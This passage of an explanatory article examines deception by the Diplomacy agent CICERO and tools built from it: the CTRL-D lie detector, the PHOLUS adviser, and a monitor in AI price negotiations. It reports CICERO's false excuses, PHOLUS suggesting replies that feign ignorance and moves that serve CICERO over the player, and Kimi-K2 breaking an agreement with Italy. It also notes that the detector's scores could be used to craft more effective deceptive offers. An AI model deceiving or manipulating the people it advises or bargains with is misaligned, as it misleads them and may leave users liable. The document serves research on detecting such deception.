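Measuring broken promises per message also makes an agent that sends more messages look more honest. CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat and humans about 107. Across promises to everyone, CICERO broke about 1.3 per seat and humans about 1.4, which is almost no difference.

The detector misses deceit that doesn't involve a specific move. In one game, a human playing Italy deceitfully accepted an alliance with CICERO's Turkey without promising an order that could be checked. The detector also looks back only one message, so it can miss a deal that two players reach over a long conversation. It would also miss most of what Zijlstra described, because staying silent or apologizing for missing a message doesn't involve a promise.

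The human players also labelled their own lies, marking 273 of their messages to CICERO and 45 of their messages to other humans. That is 5.3% of the 5,151 messages they sent to CICERO and 2.0% of the 2,276 they sent to each other, so they lied to CICERO between two and three times as often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives the figures as 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference, because it divides both counts by the total number of messages that humans sent. The team suggests that players lied more to CICERO because they expected it not to hold a grudge. There is no matching figure for CICERO, which did not label its own messages.

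Players nonetheless suspected CICERO more. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, against 7.1% of those from other humans. These suspicions were often wrong. Between humans, players caught only 5 of the 45 lies and wrongly suspected 157 other messages. Players also became good at recognising the bot. Their F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Many may have distrusted CICERO because it was a machine, or because its messages read oddly.

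The same problem affects the persuasion results. CICERO and humans both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but humans' attempts on each other succeeded about twice as often as CICERO's attempts on them. The persuasion detector was more reliable, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, so the gap is probably real in these games. CICERO might do better with people who, like the players in Meta's league, don't know that a bot is playing.

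### Whether the talking mattered

Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped CICERO win game 438141. The Maryland-led team's other experiment gives reason to doubt that sending messages contributes much to CICERO's results in general. The team ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. The three wrote normally in 60 games, sent only messages about game actions in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the last 60.

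Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages about game actions, the most useful kind of communication, added only 0.2 more than random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9). The assigned power thus had about 14 times as much effect as the most useful messages, and the data are consistent with message content making no difference.

These results suggest that CICERO wins mainly through planning. They don't rule out that a false promise decided the France game, because copies of CICERO are harder to persuade than people, who may leave a border undefended if they believe a promise. CICERO's suggestions changed another copy's moves 7.0% of the time and humans' moves 10.9% of the time.

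## Reusing CICERO's parts to detect lies and advise players

The Maryland-led team could count broken promises only after a game, once it had the final orders. It has since used CICERO's released models to build two tools that could help a person during a game. CTRL-D estimates whether a message is a lie, and PHOLUS shows a player what CICERO would do in their place.

DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT) programme funded both. FACT was motivated by the concern that people accept an AI system's output uncritically when the system is easy to use. It funds software that determines when to slow a conversation down, for instance by asking "Have you explored other options?" DARPA calls such an interruption friction, and a warning that an ally's offer looks deceptive would be one example.

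### How CTRL-D scores a proposal

Wongkamjan and colleagues explain CTRL-D with a message from Austria to its ally Italy: "Help, Turkey will definitely attack me in Serbia, please support hold!" Italy's unit in Trieste could give this support. But Austria may want Trieste for itself, and an Italian unit supporting Serbia won't attack Vienna.

CTRL-D first translates the message into AMR, the notation the team had used to count broken promises. It then extracts the proposed moves, which are for Italy to support Serbia and for Austria's unit there to hold. Finally, it uses CICERO's value function to estimate the reward each player could expect if they did or didn't go along with the proposal.

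Call the possible victim V and the possible deceiver D. Let u_V(x, y) be V's expected reward when V plays x and D plays y, and let u_D(x, y) be D's. The three scores are

bait = u_V(comply, keep) − u_V(own plan, keep)

switch = u_V(comply, keep) − u_V(comply, betray)

edge = u_D(comply, betray) − u_D(own plan, betray)

Bait is what the victim seems to gain by agreeing, if the deceiver keeps the promise. Switch is what the victim loses if the deceiver breaks it. Edge is how much a deceiver who breaks the promise gains from the victim's compliance. The victim's "own plan" is a set of orders drawn from CICERO's policy, and "betray" stands for other orders the deceiver might play.

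For Austria's message, Wongkamjan and colleagues report scores of 0.054 for bait, 0.102 for switch and 0.011 for edge, but not the rewards used to calculate them. The rewards in this table are invented to produce the same scores.

| Italy's move | Austria's move | Italy's reward (invented) | Austria's reward (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Serbia | Holds | 0.200 | 0.130 |
| Attacks Vienna | Holds | 0.146 | not needed |
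| Supports Serbia | Attacks Trieste | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| Attacks Vienna | Attacks Trieste | not needed | 0.099 |

If Austria is honest, Italy's reward is 0.200 for helping and 0.146 for attacking Vienna, so the bait is 0.054. If Italy helps but Austria attacks Trieste, Italy's reward falls to 0.098, so the switch is 0.102. Austria's attack is worth 0.110 to Austria when Italy helps and 0.099 when it doesn't, so the edge is 0.011.

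High scores don't prove that an offer is a lie, because almost any offer worth accepting will hurt the player if the other side breaks it. CTRL-D therefore also runs the message through BERT, a language model that converts text into a list of numbers. A small neural network uses those numbers and the three scores to estimate the probability that the message is deceptive.

The scores don't measure whether the deceiver does better by betraying than by keeping the promise, which seems important. In the invented example, Austria would get 0.130 by holding Serbia with Italy's help and only 0.110 by attacking Trieste, so it has no reason to lie. If holding Serbia got it only 0.050, Austria would have a strong reason to lie, but bait, switch and edge would not change.

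The team put CTRL-D's code in ALLAN-DIP's copy of the repository, inside the subfolder that *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* places under the AGPL. The value function's weights remain under their non-commercial licence, so anyone who wants to offer CTRL-D as an online service has to deal with both sets of terms.

### How many lies it caught

The test messages came from *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), for which Peskov, Cheng and colleagues collected twelve games between humans. Senders marked their own lies, and recipients marked the messages they suspected. The games contain 17,289 messages, including 842 annotated lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained CTRL-D on 1,844 of the messages and tested it on another 1,000, 80 of them lies.

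CTRL-D flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19 of them, a precision of 0.95. It missed the other 61 lies, so its recall was 0.238. Because it flagged so few messages, the precision is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.99.

The one false alarm was a message in which Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking this promise, but kept it. CTRL-D can detect an opportunity to betray someone, but the sender may not take it.

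Of the 61 missed lies, 41 had no logical form from which to extract a proposal, so the value function had nothing to score. The other 20 were mistranslated into AMR. When the team corrected those translations by hand, CTRL-D caught about five more lies, and recall rose to 0.30. On messages that explicitly proposed moves, recall was 0.413 and precision 0.868. But only 286 of the 842 lies in the full collection contain words such as "support" or "attack", so even with perfect translation, detecting most lies would depend on the text model alone.

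It is also unclear how much CICERO contributed. On its project page, the University of Maryland says that information about what a sender has to gain "dramatically improves" lie detection. The main results don't include the same classifier without the three scores, which would test that claim. They include an older text-based network from Peskov and colleagues, which had a precision of 0.263, but it differs from CTRL-D in other ways too.

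The players who received the messages caught 20% of the lies, and about three in four of their suspicions were wrong. CTRL-D caught roughly as many lies as the players did, with far fewer false alarms. It would be most useful if it caught lies that people miss, but these totals don't show how many of the lies it caught were ones the players missed.

### What the warnings would be worth

Wongkamjan and colleagues describe their method under the heading "Recall-Oriented Lie Detection for Friction", and in an earlier version of their paper they stated the goal as maximising recall, meaning catching as many lies as possible. CTRL-D, by contrast, gives few warnings, and most of them are right.

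In the twelve human games, each player received about 206 messages on average, of which about ten were lies. At the rates in the test, CTRL-D would catch two or three of those lies. It would give the player a false alarm only about once every five games, so a player who sees a warning would have good reason to stop and think.

In the test, messages that CTRL-D didn't flag were only slightly less likely to be lies than messages overall (6.2% compared with 8%). A player who took the lack of a warning as a sign of honesty could easily end up worse off than one with no detector, so a tool built on CTRL-D should never label a message as safe.

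A designer could catch more lies by having the detector warn players at a lower estimated probability of a lie, but Wongkamjan and colleagues report results for only one threshold. A lower threshold would also produce more false warnings, which are harmful in Diplomacy because a player who turns down honest offers soon runs out of allies.

### The Llama comparison

The team compared CTRL-D with Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the small model behind DipLLM. They gave Llama the board, the messages and the orders that CICERO predicted for the sender, then asked whether the sender was being deceptive. Llama caught 55% of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages, including 412 true ones. Its precision was 0.095, barely better than the 0.08 expected from picking messages at random.

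Another version used Llama to check whether each predicted order fitted the conversation, and flagged a sender when at least half didn't. It caught only 6.5% of the lies, with a precision of 0.147, partly because a position usually allows many reasonable moves. A sender who promises a different move from the one CICERO predicted may honestly prefer it.

These results show that CTRL-D beat one small model from 2024, but not how well current models would do. The comparison was also uneven, because CTRL-D had trained on labelled lies while Llama, according to the team's project summary, had only a prompt. For anyone choosing a detector today, a more useful test would be to run a current general model on the same 1,000 messages, with and without the three scores.

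### The test on Meta's dataset

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on messages from the webDiplomacy dataset, which Meta had let them access. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so reviewers read the earlier messages and compared each sender's promises with their final orders. They confirmed 72.7% of CTRL-D's flags, compared with 28.2% of those from the version of Llama that checked orders one by one.

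This measures something different from the first test. The reviewers could confirm only broken commitments about moves, which include honest changes of plan, and couldn't confirm other kinds of lies. The test also doesn't measure recall, but if 5% of the messages were lies, as in the twelve annotated games, CTRL-D would have caught about a fifth of them, close to its earlier result.

The team is almost certainly mistaken in describing this dataset as partly CICERO's own messages, since Bakhtin and colleagues used these games to train CICERO. CICERO sent its 5,277 league messages later, and even if all of them had been added, they would make up only 0.04% of the total.

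CTRL-D has therefore been tested on lies told by humans, but not on messages written by AI systems. Such messages would make a good test. In one game run by Duffy and colleagues, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to pull back two armies and promised to redirect one of its own in return. France later invaded, although Italy had kept their agreements. The message named specific moves for both sides, which is the kind of proposal CTRL-D handles best.

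### PHOLUS, an adviser for human players

PHOLUS follows the game from one player's point of view and shows the orders CICERO would enter and the messages it would send. It updates this advice whenever the player sends a message, and the player decides what to use. Gu and colleagues named it after a centaur, a reference to "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team.

The team tested it in 12 games with 41 human players. The novices had never played Diplomacy and barely knew the rules, while the veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. Every turn, the team randomly assigned each player one of four settings: no advice, messages only, moves only, or both. Because the same person plays some turns with help and some without, differences in skill between players affect the results less.

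| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

The acceptance rates don't show exactly how much the advice influenced novices, because novices often had the same idea already. At the start of a turn, an average of 80% of their planned orders matched PHOLUS's. That fell by about 10 percentage points by the end of the turn, after they had talked to other players. Gu and colleagues take this drop as a sign that novices didn't follow the advice blindly, which seems fair.

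The rates for messages probably understate PHOLUS's influence, since players often reworded its suggestions. For example, PHOLUS proposed "bounce in Galicia again?" and the player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" The team measured such overlap by comparing the AMR versions of the two texts, and this pair scored 0.74 out of 1. But the measure is crude, as another pair shows. PHOLUS suggested warning Turkey about a Russian attack, and the player instead told Turkey about plans to hold Marseilles. That pair still scored 0.55, about the same as one in which the player kept the point of the advice.

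Gu and colleagues tested whether advice helped by fitting a linear regression to the supply centres each player gained or lost per turn, controlling for the power played, the turn number and the player's experience. Receiving both kinds of advice was associated with the largest gains, and receiving only move advice with a small gain. Receiving only message advice, or no advice, was associated with losses. The coefficient for no advice was about −0.05 centres per turn, or a loss of roughly one centre over the 26 turns an average player took.

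The way the team measured success may partly explain the poor result for messages alone. A good message may help several turns later, when the player has a different setting, and the regression would then attribute the benefit to the wrong setting. Another possible reason is that a message written by CICERO works badly when the player doesn't know which moves CICERO had planned.

Gu and colleagues say that PHOLUS lets novices compete with experienced players. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player went out early, and in the other four the novices finished with more centres than they started with. This is encouraging, but five games are very few, and no group of novices played whole games without help. CICERO still won eight of the twelve games.

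### Advice from an agent built to win

In the fifth game, the player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the surprise attack, PHOLUS suggested replies that Gu and colleagues describe as feigning ignorance. One was "I thought you were lying", and another brought up Turkey. The player ignored these suggestions and asked Turkey to support Warsaw. Turkey did, and the player kept the city.

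The player's own idea was better and didn't require deceiving anyone. CICERO's intent filter was unlikely to stop the suggested replies because they concerned the previous turn, as did CICERO's own excuses about unseen messages. CICERO loses the other player's trust when it makes a false excuse while playing for itself, but when it advises a person, the excuse goes out under that person's name and they face the consequences. This hardly matters in a board game, but in a real negotiation the user could be liable for the excuse.

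Move advice can also conflict with what the player wants. Gu and colleagues found that PHOLUS sometimes recommended hostile moves against a power the player hoped to ally with, and they suspect that it serves CICERO's intentions more than the player's. Players cannot give PHOLUS instructions such as "stay friends with Germany and deal with Austria first". In *Offload files and notes from CHIRON*, the developer aphedges describes a similar problem in a later version of the adviser, with logs from August 2025. When CICERO determined that there should be a truce, the adviser stopped giving advice and just voted for a draw, even if the player wanted to fight on.

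Anyone who builds an adviser from a competitive agent should therefore ask for the player's goals first, and check suggested messages for false statements about the past as well as the coming turn. CTRL-D's scores wouldn't solve this, and an adviser could even use them to search for offers that score high on bait and edge, which would make it better at deceiving people.

### No live trial yet

Wongkamjan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they hoped to test their warnings on people during real games. In November 2026, the University of Maryland's page for the project listed CTRL-D and PHOLUS as its latest work and did not list such a trial.

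*Looking Into The Past* (2026) uses earlier dialogue to detect lies in a hidden-role game, where players conceal which side they are on. The same method might help detect lies that contain no proposal, which CTRL-D mostly misses.

The closest thing to a live trial is *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), in which AI agents bargain over a price while a monitor checks for deception by the seller. In every pairing of models, more negotiations ended without a deal when the monitor was on. In one pairing of Qwen models, the share rose from about 8% to 41%, even though the seller wasn't told about the monitor. Warnings can evidently change what a buyer does, but some of the abandoned deals may have been good ones.

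People may react quite differently. Veterans rejected more than nine in ten of PHOLUS's suggestions and might ignore warnings just as readily. The team could test this fairly easily, because PHOLUS already assigns advice at random each turn. Adding CTRL-D's warnings as a fifth setting would show whether players change their orders after a warning and how often they drop an honest ally because of one.
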